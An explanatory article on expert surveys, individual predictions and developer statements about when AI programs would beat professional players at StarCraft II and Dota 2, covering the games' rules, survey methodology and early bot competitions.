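# Forecasts of AI Beating Professionals at StarCraft and Dota 2, and What Happened

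## What are StarCraft II and Dota 2, and why did people forecast when AI would win at them?

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are competitive video games with millions of players and some full-time professionals. Blizzard Entertainment released StarCraft II in 2010 as the sequel to StarCraft (1998), and Valve Corporation released Dota 2 in 2013. Both belong to the family of real-time strategy games, in which all players act at once while managing an economy and an army. Between 2016 and 2019, AI researchers, forecasting platforms and the developers of game-playing programs tried to predict when a program would beat the best humans at them. In 2019, two programs came close enough that people disagreed about which forecasts had come true. AlphaStar, from the London company DeepMind, reached the top league of StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, from the AI company OpenAI, beat the reigning world champions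 of Dota 2.

### A match of StarCraft II

A standard competitive match is between two players, who each start by choosing one of three factions, called races: Terran, Protoss or Zerg. Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues describe the races of the original game in *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*. Terran units are versatile. Protoss units are strong but take a lot of time and resources to make. Zerg units are weak but take few resources, so a Zerg player tries to overwhelm the opponent with numbers. The races play so differently that professionals specialise in one, and they are weaker opponents than their reputations suggest when they play another.

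Both players start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and vespene gas, which the player spends on more workers, on buildings that produce fighting units, and on research that unlocks better ones. These all draw on the same income, so spending more on one leaves less for the others. A player who puts everything into a very early attack, called a "rush", may win within minutes, but if the attack fails, he has a poorer economy than an opponent who kept investing. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that introduced the program, compares the game to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy beats all others. A player loses when the opponent has destroyed all of his buildings. Many matches last between 5 and 30 minutes, according to *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* (2014), and some last an hour.

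Under a rule called fog of war, players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they must send scouts to find out what the opponent is building, remember what the scouts saw and guess the rest. The screen also shows only one section of the map at a time, so players move this view, called the camera, between bases and battles with the help of a small overview map.

Players divide the skills of the game into macro and micro. Macro is running the economy, which means expanding at the right time and keeping production going. Micro is controlling individual units in combat, such as pulling a damaged unit out of the line before it dies, and good micro can let a smaller army win a battle. Both require the player to issue commands, and a player's speed is usually measured in actions per minute (APM). Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, report that humans play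 at roughly 30 to 300 APM, rising with skill, and that professionals often spike above 500.

Most people play online, against strangers of similar skill whom Blizzard's matchmaking system selects for them. This ranked play is the ladder. Every player on it has a Match Making Rating (MMR), which rises with wins and falls with losses much as an Elo rating does in chess. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the scientific paper on AlphaStar, give the model behind it. For two players with well-established ratings r and s, the chance that the first beats the second is about

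Φ((r − s) / 568),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal curve. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives about 57%, and a lead of 568 points about 84%. For a sense of the scale, a rating above 3,500 put a player in the top 22% when DeepMind collected its training games, and the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch stood at about 6,300.

The ladder sorts players into seven leagues, from Bronze up to Grandmaster, which is reserved for the top 200 players in each region (Korzekwa 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*). The European server had about 90,000 ranked players in 2019, so its Grandmaster league held roughly the best 0.2% of them. The strongest professionals are a much smaller group, and a program could reach Grandmaster and still lose to most of them.

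### A match of Dota 2

Dota 2 is a five-against-five team game in which each player controls one character, called a hero, instead of an army. Before play starts, the ten players choose heroes with different abilities from a shared set called the hero pool, which had 117 heroes in the full game at the time of OpenAI's matches. A bad selection can decide a match. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) mention in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper on OpenAI Five, that some human opponents quit straight after an unfavourable selection, before the main game had begun.

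The map is a square with the two bases in opposite corners. Each base contains a large structure called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the enemy's ancient. Both sides constantly send out small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps, which walk towards the enemy base and attack any enemy units and buildings they meet. Players collect gold from creeps and use it to buy items for their heroes, whose abilities also improve during the match. Fog of war applies here too, but teammates share their vision. A match takes about 45 minutes.

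Dota 2 players have less to manage than StarCraft II players because they don't build bases or train armies. In the *Fortune* report *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2*, Kahn (2019) judged that Dota 2 also involves less long-term strategy, but that coordination between teammates with different abilities makes it particularly difficult. Professionals play for high stakes, with a prize pool of more than 35 million dollars at the 2019 world championship.

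### How large the games are beside chess and Go

Researchers usually compare games by the number of options at each decision and the number of decisions in a match. The figures below for chess, Go and Dota 2 come from Berner and colleagues, and those for StarCraft II come from the two papers by Vinyals and colleagues.

| Game | Options at each decision | Decisions in a match | What a player sees |
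|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 35 | about 80 | the whole board |
| Go | about 250 | about 150 | the whole board |
| StarCraft II | about 10^8 to 10^26, depending on the interface | thousands, in about 10 minutes | the area near own units |
| Dota 2 | 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero | about 20,000 per hero, in about 45 minutes | the area near the team's units |

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so the system made a little over 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game (45 × 60 × 30 / 4).

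The number of options in the StarCraft II entry depends on what the program's designers count as one action. In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues estimated about 10^8 possibilities for an interface that imitates a mouse. The figure for AlphaStar was about 10^26, because a single action specifies the command, any subset of the player's units, the target and when to make the next decision. Ontañón and colleagues had earlier estimated between 10^50 and 10^200 options at a given instant in the original StarCraft, assuming that a player controls 50 to 200 units, that each has about 10 sensible orders available, and that a program may command all of them at once. All these figures are far larger than those for chess, but they overstate the difficulty because many of the options are nearly the same. For example, sending a unit to one spot rather than the spot beside it usually makes no difference.

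### How a program learns to play

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward. The program repeatedly observes the state of the game and picks an action, and from time to time it receives a number, the reward. It chooses actions using a policy, a function that turns everything observed so far into a probability for each possible action. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable weights. Training adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable. The natural reward in StarCraft II is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This measures the result directly, but it comes only after thousands of actions, and the training process must work out which of them contributed. Designers can instead give smaller rewards during the game. OpenAI did so for Dota 2,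 based on events such as collecting resources or the death of a character, and found these rewards important for successful training. However, a program can learn to collect more of these smaller rewards without getting better at winning. For example, StarCraft II's running score rises with every mineral mined, but Vinyals and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it tracks victory only to some extent.

A learning program also needs opponents, and humans are too few and too slow. In self-play, the program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does and training can run on thousands of computers at once. This had worked very well in chess and Go. In a game with a rock-paper-scissors structure, however, self-play can go in circles without making overall progress. For example, version B learns to beat A, C learns to beat B, and then the program rediscovers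 A, which beats C. The standard remedy is to keep old versions in the pool of opponents. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. Even then, the program meets only strategies that some version of itself happened to find, and a human opponent may try something else.

### Why these games became the next target

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated a world champion at Go, the board game in which top human players had stayed ahead of computers the longest. It combined reinforcement learning with tree search, which examines many possible continuations before each move. Tree search suits games in which players take turns and see the whole board. In StarCraft, much of the position is hidden, and the state of the game can change 24 times a second, so a player has about 42 milliseconds before the position can change. Ontañón and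 colleagues concluded that standard game-tree search could not be applied to StarCraft without some simplification of the game.

That is much of what attracted DeepMind, which announced in November 2016 that it would work with Blizzard to open StarCraft II to AI researchers. Vinyals (2016), in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, argued that the game would demand memory, long-range planning and the ability to adapt plans to new information, and called it a bridge to "the messiness of the real-world". Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist who had worked on StarCraft programs but not on AlphaStar, told Kahn in 2019 that the game was hard "in multiple ways at once", whereas earlier AI software had usually tackled one such difficulty at a time. OpenAI chose Dota 2 for similar reasons: long matches, hidden information and a very large number of things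 to observe and do.

Commercial games also had practical advantages for researchers. Somebody else had already fixed the rules, so researchers could not quietly adjust the problem until their method solved it. Many copies of a game could run at once on ordinary computers. There were also many skilled human players to measure an AI against, which Korzekwa gives as one of the two main reasons for choosing StarCraft II, along with its difficulty for AI.

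The programs of the day were far behind those humans. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that programs able to beat someone who has just learned the game have been possible since the first StarCraft came out in 1998. He calls this estimate uncertain because it rests on private conversations with people who write such programs. From 2010, researchers and hobbyists entered their programs, known as bots, in annual tournaments of the original StarCraft. Most bots combined hand-written rules with separate algorithms for subtasks such as path-finding or the order of construction.

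*Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions* (Buro and Churchill, 2012) describes a 2011 match between Skynet, the bot that won that year's tournament, and Oriol Vinyals, a former StarCraft professional who would later co-lead the AlphaStar project. Skynet opened well, but Vinyals won easily. The bot attacked a defended base when the attack could not succeed, failed to adapt when he changed strategy mid-game, and shot at his medics in the final battle while his tanks broke through. Vinyals rated its economy and unit control as good and its strategic decisions as bad.

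Around 2013 the best bots ranked between D and D+ on a popular online ladder, where average amateurs held C+ to B and professionals A− to A+. The bots improved after that but still posed no threat to professionals. *The Current State of StarCraft AI Competitions and Bots* (Čertický and Churchill, 2017) placed them at "an amateur human level". It also describes how LetaBot won a tournament in the winter of 2016–17 with strategies its author had written in advance against particular opponents, including a rush with worker units in the final. When DeepMind released its StarCraft II research tools in August 2017, its own reinforcement-learning programs had made no significant progress on the full game. Vinyals had written the previous November that the field was "still a long way" from challenging a professional.

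By the end of 2016, AI was still far behind professional players, and a well-funded laboratory intended to close the gap. Games also suit forecasting because a victory over a champion has a definite date and anyone can watch it. Korzekwa contrasts games with other targets of AI research, such as driving a car, which has no simple condition for winning, and writing novels, which has no clear measure of quality. It was natural for the 2016 survey of AI researchers to include StarCraft among its milestones, and for other forecasters to take up the same question.

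### What it takes to settle a forecast

Resolution is the judgement of whether a predicted event happened, based on the forecast's own wording. People who agree on every fact about a match could still disagree on whether it fulfils the forecast "AI will beat professionals at StarCraft by 2020".

Whether AI has beaten professionals depends on which opponents and rules count. Beating a professional, a top professional and the world champion are different standards, and so is reaching a given rank on the ladder, where the system assigns opponents. StarCraft professionals specialise in one race, so it also matters whether the human played his own. AlphaStar's first matches against professionals used one race on one map, and OpenAI Five's matches against the world champions allowed 17 of the 117 heroes. A forecaster who had the full game in mind could reject both as wins.

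Humans play by looking at a screen and using a mouse and keyboard. A program can instead read a list of all visible units directly from the game's software and send back commands, thousands of times a minute unless its designers prevent it. In 2016 Vinyals wrote that DeepMind's programs would have to keep within human limits on actions per minute and would ultimately play from the pixels on the screen. How strict such limits should be is a matter of judgement, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge in the AlphaStar paper that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness for real-time matches between humans and computers.

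The number of games also matters. A program with a 30% chance of winning any single game against a human team will still win a best-of-three match about 22% of the time, so one such victory is weak evidence that the program is the better side. A longer series is better evidence, since a player has only a 1 in 32 chance of beating an equal opponent 5–0. But even a long run of wins against opponents who meet the program once, or do not know what they are facing, is weak evidence of how it would fare against people with time to study it. Berner and colleagues acknowledged that a single showmatch against champions does not prove a broad understanding of the challenges human players can present. They opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days to find out whether people could exploit it.

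These details can decide how a forecast resolves years later. The 2016 survey specified a program that receives only a video of the screen. AlphaStar read the game's data directly, so in September 2019, nine months after its first wins over professionals, Korzekwa judged that the survey's prediction had not yet resolved.

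## What did surveyed AI researchers predict for StarCraft?

In May and June 2016, about five months before DeepMind announced its work on StarCraft II, researchers asked machine-learning specialists when AI would match the best human players at StarCraft. The median answers were 2 years for a 10% chance, 5 years for a 50% chance and 10 years for a 90% chance, or 2018, 2021 and 2026. These medians come from only about a dozen people. Another dozen answered the same question in a different form and were less confident.

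Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) presents the main results. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016), a longer account on the project's website, gives the median answers for every task.

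### Who answered

The team invited everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the survey's content, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. Most respondents (82%) worked in universities. On average, they had fewer citations than a sample of non-respondents (about 2,700 against 4,500) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1), differences that Grace and colleagues considered small.

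The respondents were experts in machine learning generally, and the survey did not direct the StarCraft question to those who worked on games. Some who answered it may have known little about StarCraft beyond the short description in the question.

StarCraft was one of 32 narrow tasks in the survey, alongside folding laundry, writing a hit song and proving publishable theorems. Each participant saw four randomly chosen tasks in one of two framings. In the fixed-probabilities framing, participants gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

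StarCraft received 24 answers, the fewest of all 32 tasks. If all 352 people had answered four tasks each, tasks would have averaged 44 answers (352 × 4 / 32), or 22 in each framing. The counts in the paper add up to only about 1,200 answers, or about 37 per task, so some participants must have skipped the tasks or left the survey before reaching them. Random assignment also spread the answers unevenly across tasks. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) later re-analysed the 2016 data in *Forecasting AI Progress* and counted 12 people in each framing of the StarCraft question.

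### What the question asked

Participants estimated when an AI "given a video of the screen" could "beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time". The question described StarCraft II as a game with continuous play, a huge number of possible actions, hidden enemies and long-term strategy.

This is a high standard in some ways, because the opponents are the very best players and the program has to recognise units from the pixels. But an even record against them is enough, and the question sets no limit on actions per minute, so a program that won through superhuman speed would still qualify. The wording also doesn't specify how many games the program must play, who counts as the best, or whether it must handle all three races.

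The paper leaves out the screen condition. In its table of task descriptions, the StarCraft entry breaks off after "at least 50" and jumps to the description of the game, probably because an unprotected percent sign made LaTeX, a typesetting program common for scientific papers, ignore the rest of the line. Participants did see the condition, which appears in both framings in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire. A reader who relies on the paper alone could conclude that a program reading the game's data directly would meet the standard.

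The screen condition is also somewhat ambiguous. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets it as restricting what the AI receives while playing, but not what it trains on. On this reading, a developer could train the program on recorded games or the game's internal data, as long as it played from the video. This seems the natural reading, because other tasks in the survey state limits on training explicitly.

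The survey asked when the task would be feasible, which it defined to mean that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to, and participants were to ignore whether any lab would. An even chance by mid-2021 is therefore a forecast about what labs could do, and a lab that started then might need until mid-2022 to show a result. The definition also makes the forecast hard to check, because a public win would prove that the task is feasible, but the absence of one could mean either that labs cannot do it or that none has tried.

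### The answers

The table shows the StarCraft answers in both framings, with medians from the two published analyses and the spread from Zhang and colleagues.

| Question | Median, AI Impacts | Median, Zhang and colleagues | Middle half of answers | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 2 | 1 to 5 | 1 and 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 5 | 5 | 4 to 8.5 | 2 and 60 |
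| Years until a 90% chance | 10 | 10 | 8.2 to 20 | 5 and 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 70% | 55% | 20% to 83% | 5% and 100% |
| Chance within 20 years | 90% | 85% | 38% to 96% | 10% and 100% |
| Chance within 50 years | 99% | 97% | 58% to 100% | 40% and 100% |

The two analyses agree on the fixed-probabilities framing and disagree on the fixed-years framing. One extra respondent could explain the disagreement. The median of 12 answers is the midpoint between the sixth and the seventh. If those answers for ten years were 40% and 70%, the median would be 55%, and a thirteenth person with a high answer would move it to 70%. The same holds for twenty years if the middle answers were 80% and 90%, and for fifty years if they were 95% and 99%. These middle answers are reconstructed from the published numbers, but they show how much one person can move the median in a group this small.

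People also disagreed widely. In the fixed-years group, one person gave a 5% chance within ten years and another gave 100%. Twelve answers are also too few to estimate the whole field's view precisely. If the 12 people were a random sample of machine-learning researchers, there would be about a 96% chance that the median for all researchers lay between the third-lowest and third-highest answers. For the even-chance question, that range is at least as wide as 4 to 8.5 years, so asking a different dozen people could easily have moved the headline date from 2021 to 2020 or 2024.

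### Two answers for the same date

The two framings produced different forecasts, though they should have agreed because both ask about the same curve of probability over time. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median participant expected the chance to reach 90% after ten years, in mid-2026. In the fixed-years framing, the median chance for that date was 70%, or 55% according to Zhang and colleagues. On AI Impacts' figures, it reached 90% only after twenty years.

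With a dozen people in each group, this gap could be due to chance, but similar gaps appeared throughout the survey. The median date for a 90% chance was exactly ten years away for StarCraft and five other tasks: phone banking, sorting long lists of numbers, answering factual questions, folding laundry, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. When other participants were asked how likely each task was within ten years, their median answers ranged from 40% to 70%, with StarCraft the highest. The gap also appeared in the survey's most general question, about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People who gave a date put a 50% chance 40 years away, while people who gave a probability for 40 years put it at 30%.

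For StarCraft, the two groups disagreed more about when AI would be almost certain to succeed than about when it would have a 50% chance. A smooth curve passing close to one group's answers of 70%, 90% and 99% at 10, 20 and 50 years crosses 50% a little before six years, close to the other group's 5 years. But if Zhang and colleagues' lower medians are right, the curve reaches 50% after about nine years, in 2025, and the groups also disagreed about the 50% date. Grace and colleagues knew of no clear guidance on which framing gives more accurate predictions, so they averaged the two.

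### How the paper arrived at six years

The paper gives a single StarCraft estimate of 6 years, which matches neither of the medians above. AI Impacts warns that "median" in the paper means the date at which a combined probability curve reaches 50%, not the middle of the individual answers.

The calculation has three steps. First, Grace and colleagues turned each person's three answers into a full curve. They used the gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for waiting times that has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. For each person, they chose the k and θ that minimised

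(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²,

where F(t) is the curve's probability that the task is feasible within t years, and the t and p values are the person's dates and probabilities. Someone who answered 2, 5 and 10 years, for example, gets a curve with a shape of about 3 and a scale of about 1.9 years. That curve gives 9% after 2 years, 50% after 5 and 90% after 10, so it fits almost perfectly. The second step was to average the curves of all 24 people, from both framings, at each date. The third was to find the date at which this average reached 50%.

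Averaging the probabilities brings in the later forecasts of the fixed-years group, which the 5-year median leaves out, and gives weight to minority views, which a median ignores. In the fixed-years group, the median chance within 50 years was 97%, but the mean was only 80% because a few people remained doubtful. Outliers still affect an average of probabilities less than an average of dates. The mean of the 12 even-chance dates was as high as 10.8 years mostly because one person answered 60. In an average of probabilities, that person would add almost nothing to the curve for the first few years, even if they had answered 600.

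Zhang and colleagues applied a second method to the same answers. They took the median shape and the median scale across all participants and drew one curve from those two numbers, which makes the result less sensitive to outliers. The two methods compare as follows for StarCraft:

| Method | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone's curves (the 2017 paper) | 2018.7 | 2022.5 | 2033.3 |
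| Curve from the median shape and scale | 2020.5 | 2023.3 | 2027.2 |

The two methods' dates for a 50% chance are less than a year apart, but the ranges around them are very different. An AI that met the standard in early 2019 would fall between the 25% and 75% dates under the first method, but before the 25% date under the second. Whether this would have surprised the researchers therefore depends partly on a choice of method made after they had answered.

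### StarCraft beside the other games in the survey

The survey included six other game-playing tasks. The table gives the medians from AI Impacts and the combined estimates from Grace and colleagues, sorted by the combined estimate.

| Task | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | Combined even-chance estimate | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | 90%, 95%, 99.5% | 3 years | 39 |
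| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 70%, 90%, 99% | 3.6 years | 37 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 2, 5, 10 | 70%, 90%, 99% | 6 years | 24 |
| Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice | 2, 5, 10 | 40%, 75%, 95% | 6.6 years | 33 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 5, 10, 15 | 50%, 60%, 92.5% | 8.8 years | 38 |
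| Match a novice at a random computer game after 10 minutes of practice | 5, 10, 15 | 25%, 50%, 80% | 12.4 years | 44 |
| Beat the best Go players with no more practice games than they have had | 3.5, 8.5, 19.5 | 10%, 25%, 60% | 17.6 years | 42 |

StarCraft had the fourth-earliest estimate of the 32 tasks, after Angry Birds, poker and folding laundry. The estimate was optimistic, because bots at the time still played at an amateur level.

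The Go question was about learning efficiently, which probably explains why the forecast date was so late even though AlphaGo had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol only two months before the survey began. The question allowed the program only as many training games as the best humans play. For comparison, it included estimates that AlphaGo had probably played about a hundred million games against itself and Lee about 50,000 in his life, so the program would have had to learn from about 1/2,000 as many games as AlphaGo. The StarCraft question had no such limit, and a lab could train its program for as many simulated years as its computing budget allowed. Participants seem to have expected that AI would soon match the best humans at a difficult game but take much longer to learn as quickly as they do.

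The two Atari questions and the random-game question also restricted how the program learns. One Atari question ruled out game-specific knowledge and required a win on every title, including *Frostbite*, which had given earlier programs trouble. At the time, a well-known DeepMind program beat professional testers at 47% of the games after hundreds of hours of practice on them. A StarCraft program had to master only one game, and its developers could build in as much knowledge of it as they liked. Much of the gap between StarCraft and the tasks below it in the table may therefore come from these conditions, so the order is weak evidence of which games are inherently harder.

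### The later surveys

A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues did not ask about StarCraft, so it does not show whether researchers changed their minds after AlphaStar first beat professionals in December 2018. They ran the survey in September and October 2019, after OpenAI Five had also beaten the Dota 2 world champions. They contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences and used the forecasts of 296. Of the 22 tasks in the survey, 18 came from the 2016 survey. Neither survey asked about Dota 2.

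Zhang and colleagues left out poker because an AI had already beaten top players by then, but they did not consider StarCraft settled in the same way. They wrote in 2022 that AlphaStar had beaten top players but not the very best. They also wrote, incorrectly, that it had used video input, when it actually read the game's data directly. The team also recontacted the 2016 participants, but the published results for that group do not include StarCraft.

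The closest new question was about speedruns, in which a player tries to finish a game as fast as possible. Participants gave an even chance that AI would surpass humans at speedruns of open-world games such as *Minecraft* by mid-2025. Speedruns have no opponent who adapts, so this forecast is weak evidence about StarCraft.

Forecasts for two older game tasks can be compared between 2016 and 2019, and they moved in opposite directions. The forecast date for an even chance of AI beating professional testers at all Atari games moved earlier, from 2033.7 to 2024.3, while the date for Angry Birds moved later, from 2020.6 to 2022.8. These dates come from the median-shape-and-scale method. Averaging everyone's curves, as in the 2017 paper, gives a much smaller change for Atari, from 2025.3 to 2023.0. The questions had also changed. In 2019, participants forecast when a task would be "achieved and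 made public", a stricter condition than feasibility, and the fixed-years question used 1, 5 and 10 years instead of 10, 20 and 50. The new wording could explain the later date for Angry Birds, but it less easily explains the earlier date for Atari.

AI Impacts repeated its survey between June and August 2022 with almost identical questions. It invited about 4,271 researchers, and 738 (17%) responded. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) summarizes the results on the arrival of human-level AI, its likely effects and the importance of safety research, but not those on the narrow tasks. Neither this summary nor the 2019 survey shows whether the median forecast for StarCraft changed after AlphaStar.

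## What did individual experts, the developers and prediction platforms expect?

The survey's StarCraft forecasts came from two dozen anonymous researchers. Between 2016 and 2020, an AI policy researcher, StarCraft professionals and people who built bots for the game, among others, made forecasts under their own names. The website Metaculus combined its users' predictions into collective forecasts. Forecasts of when AI would beat a professional ranged from an even chance by the end of 2018 to not within a 24-year-old champion's lifetime. People who worked on StarCraft bots mostly expected a longer wait than people who followed AI in general, and DeepMind declined to name a date.

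### Expectations after AlphaGo

After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, journalists soon began asking about StarCraft. That month Kim Kyung-joong, a computer engineering professor at Sejong University in Seoul, told *The Korea Times* that a similar win in StarCraft was still several years away, according to the technology news site HEXUS. He acknowledged that programs could already control units better than humans and about 100 times faster.

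In April 2016, The Wall Street Journal's *Computers That Crush Humans at Games Might Have Met Their Match* described enthusiasts who were confident that machines would fail at StarCraft, partly because humans are good at lying. Players can hide an attack in the fog of war, or show the opponent one plan and carry out another. But bluffing is just as central to poker, and AI beat top poker players before the decade was over.

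### Miles Brundage's two forecasts

On 4 January 2017, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published a list of forecasts with a confidence level for each, so that he could score himself later. Two were about StarCraft.

He gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. He thought that reinforcement learning and hierarchical learning, in which a program breaks a long task into smaller ones, might be enough if researchers combined them and used more hardware. But he also found it plausible that the problem needed bigger breakthroughs that would take longer. He did not know the best way to define such a match, and he admitted that he included the forecast partly because it was more interesting than others on the list. His forecast doesn't specify which StarCraft title, how many games or what limits on speed, so its conditions were much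 easier to meet than those in the 2016 survey.

Brundage's other forecast was a 60% chance that one of the top three bots in the annual StarCraft competition would use deep learning (neural networks with many layers). Deep learning had played little part in these competitions, but he had seen early results from researchers in Alberta that suggested it could help.

A year later, Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, judged the 60% forecast false because the bot that used deep learning came fourth, one place too low. He conceded that his wording was ambiguous. Deep learning had made progress on parts of the game, such as individual subtasks, and a looser reading could have made the forecast true.

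He graded all his resolved forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Brundage reported 0.22, only slightly better than that. His sum seems to include a forecast that he had decided not to count, and without it the score is 0.21. The bot forecast added (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 to the total. If the same bot had finished third, it would have added only 0.16, and his score would have been 0.19.

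The 50% forecast was still open when he wrote the review, though he had already made a bet based on it. Under the Brier score it would add 0.25 whether or not the event happened, so its score would not measure his skill. AlphaStar first beat a professional on 12 December 2018, within his deadline, but DeepMind did not announce the win until January 2019.

Brundage noticed that whenever he was wrong, he had overestimated short-term progress. His forecasts were best when he could extend a numerical trend, such as scores on Atari games, and worse when he relied on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a research area was. He had no comparable trend for StarCraft, so his 50% reflected uncertainty more than calculation.

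### What professional players and bot researchers expected in 2017

In 2017, MIT Technology Review asked two leading South Korean players how they would fare against a program of AlphaGo's quality (*StarCraft pros are ready to battle AI*). Byun Hyun Woo, the 24-year-old winner of the 2016 StarCraft II World Championship Series, did not think AI could beat a professional, "at least not in my lifetime". He argued that AlphaGo could see the whole board, whereas a StarCraft player must respond quickly to things he did not foresee. He had also noticed that programs like AlphaGo did not handle unexpected situations very well. He planned to use unconventional tactics and stop the program from scouting his base.

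Lee Jaedong, a recently retired professional, was less sure that humans would win. He pointed out that bots never tire and can issue tens of thousands of commands a minute, while top humans manage several hundred. He wanted a cap on the program's speed. Byun, who was more confident, didn't want a cap because he thought any restriction would undermine a contest between the best human and the best AI.

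The magazine asked Dave Churchill, a computer scientist at Memorial University of Newfoundland, how long it would take. Churchill had run AIIDE, the oldest of the annual bot contests, for six years, and he also advised DeepMind on its StarCraft tools. He estimated five to ten years, or 2022 to 2027, because existing bots generally played at a "low amateur" level and had never beaten a proficient human. But he warned that a month before AlphaGo appeared, most people would also have answered "five to ten years" for Go. Later that year, in WIRED's *Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft* (2017), he again called the bots mediocre.

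Churchill's warning proved more useful than the rest of his answer. Academics and hobbyists had built most of the bots he had watched. A forecaster who extrapolated from those bots' slow improvement would not have predicted DeepMind's program, which came from a large laboratory with far more computing power and a different method.

### The Sejong University contest

On 31 October 2017, Sejong University staged a public contest in the original StarCraft between four bots and Song Byung-gu. Song, 29, had won the World Cyber Games, an international e-sports tournament, in 2007. The bots were ZZZKBot from Australia, TSCMOO from Norway, Facebook's CherryPi and MJ bot, which Kim Kyung-joong's team had built at Sejong. *AI still has long way to go* (Lee, 2017) called the contest the world's first official StarCraft match between a human and bots, although humans, including Vinyals in 2011, had played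 bots before.

Song won 4–0 in about 27 minutes of play. His longest game, against MJ bot, lasted about ten and a half minutes and his shortest four and a half, according to Slashdot's *Humans Are Still Better Than AI at StarCraft*, a long extract from MIT Technology Review's report. At one point the Norwegian bot performed 19,000 actions per minute. The result counts against Lee Jaedong's view that speed might be enough. A bot dozens of times faster than Song still lost within minutes because it made poor decisions about how to use its units.

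Song told reporters that all four bots played in a rigid, stereotyped way and made mistakes when deciding how to fight, but that MJ bot impressed him by preparing for his attacks and organising its army systematically. He also found some of the bots' reactions "stunning" and blamed their losses on too much caution, according to the BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*.

Kim had expected to lose. He explained that MJ bot followed a script and could not make its own decisions in real time, the way a program that learned might. Before the contest, his team had tested it against 20 human players, and it had lost most of those games too.

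Those present did not assume that humans would keep winning for long. Song said that few companies were investing in StarCraft programs. He thought that if Google, Facebook and others put more people on the problem, humans might start losing in "less than three to four years", which would mean by 2020 or 2021. Jung Han-min, a computer science professor at the University of Science and Technology in South Korea, made a stronger prediction but gave no date. *Humans still reign supreme in StarCraft gaming* (Tyson, 2017) quotes him as saying that once bots had decision-making systems like AlphaGo's, "humans will never be able to win". Both forecasts were conditional, and Song's condition was already starting to be met, because DeepMind had been working on StarCraft II for about a year.

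An anonymous Slashdot commenter drew a similar conclusion, betting that AI would beat any human by 27 November 2020 because a program would by then have had the equivalent of 200 years of practice. This was a guess, but the amount of practice was about right. The most heavily trained AlphaStar agents had played up to 200 years of game time by the end of 2018, nearly two years before the commenter's date.

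### What DeepMind and OpenAI said in public

DeepMind was consistently cautious. When it announced the StarCraft II project with Blizzard in November 2016, both companies said a win over a top-ranked player was far away, and neither would give The Verge (2016) even a rough date.

Vinyals was no more specific in March 2018, when Groot (2018) interviewed him for Blizzard in *Checking in with the DeepMind StarCraft II Team*. Asked whether the program would beat the very best players, he said he could not predict it. He was more confident about the method. The bot he had helped build at Berkeley around 2010 knew only one to three build orders (planned sequences of construction), so an opponent could study it and find its weaknesses. He said a program that learned for itself might pick up a very large variety of tactics and counters that nobody could write by hand, "if it all works out".

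On 3 November 2018, Vinyals spoke on a panel at BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention. According to Korzekwa, he showed videos of the program's progress, including wins against the game's hardest built-in opponent. When someone asked whether people could play against it that day, he said it was "still a bit early in the research". AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 less than six weeks later.

Some of this caution may have been real uncertainty, because the program was improving quickly and Vinyals may not have known in early November how strong it would be in December. But DeepMind also had reasons to keep expectations low, and it kept the December results secret for about six weeks. Its public statements are therefore poor evidence of what its researchers privately expected.

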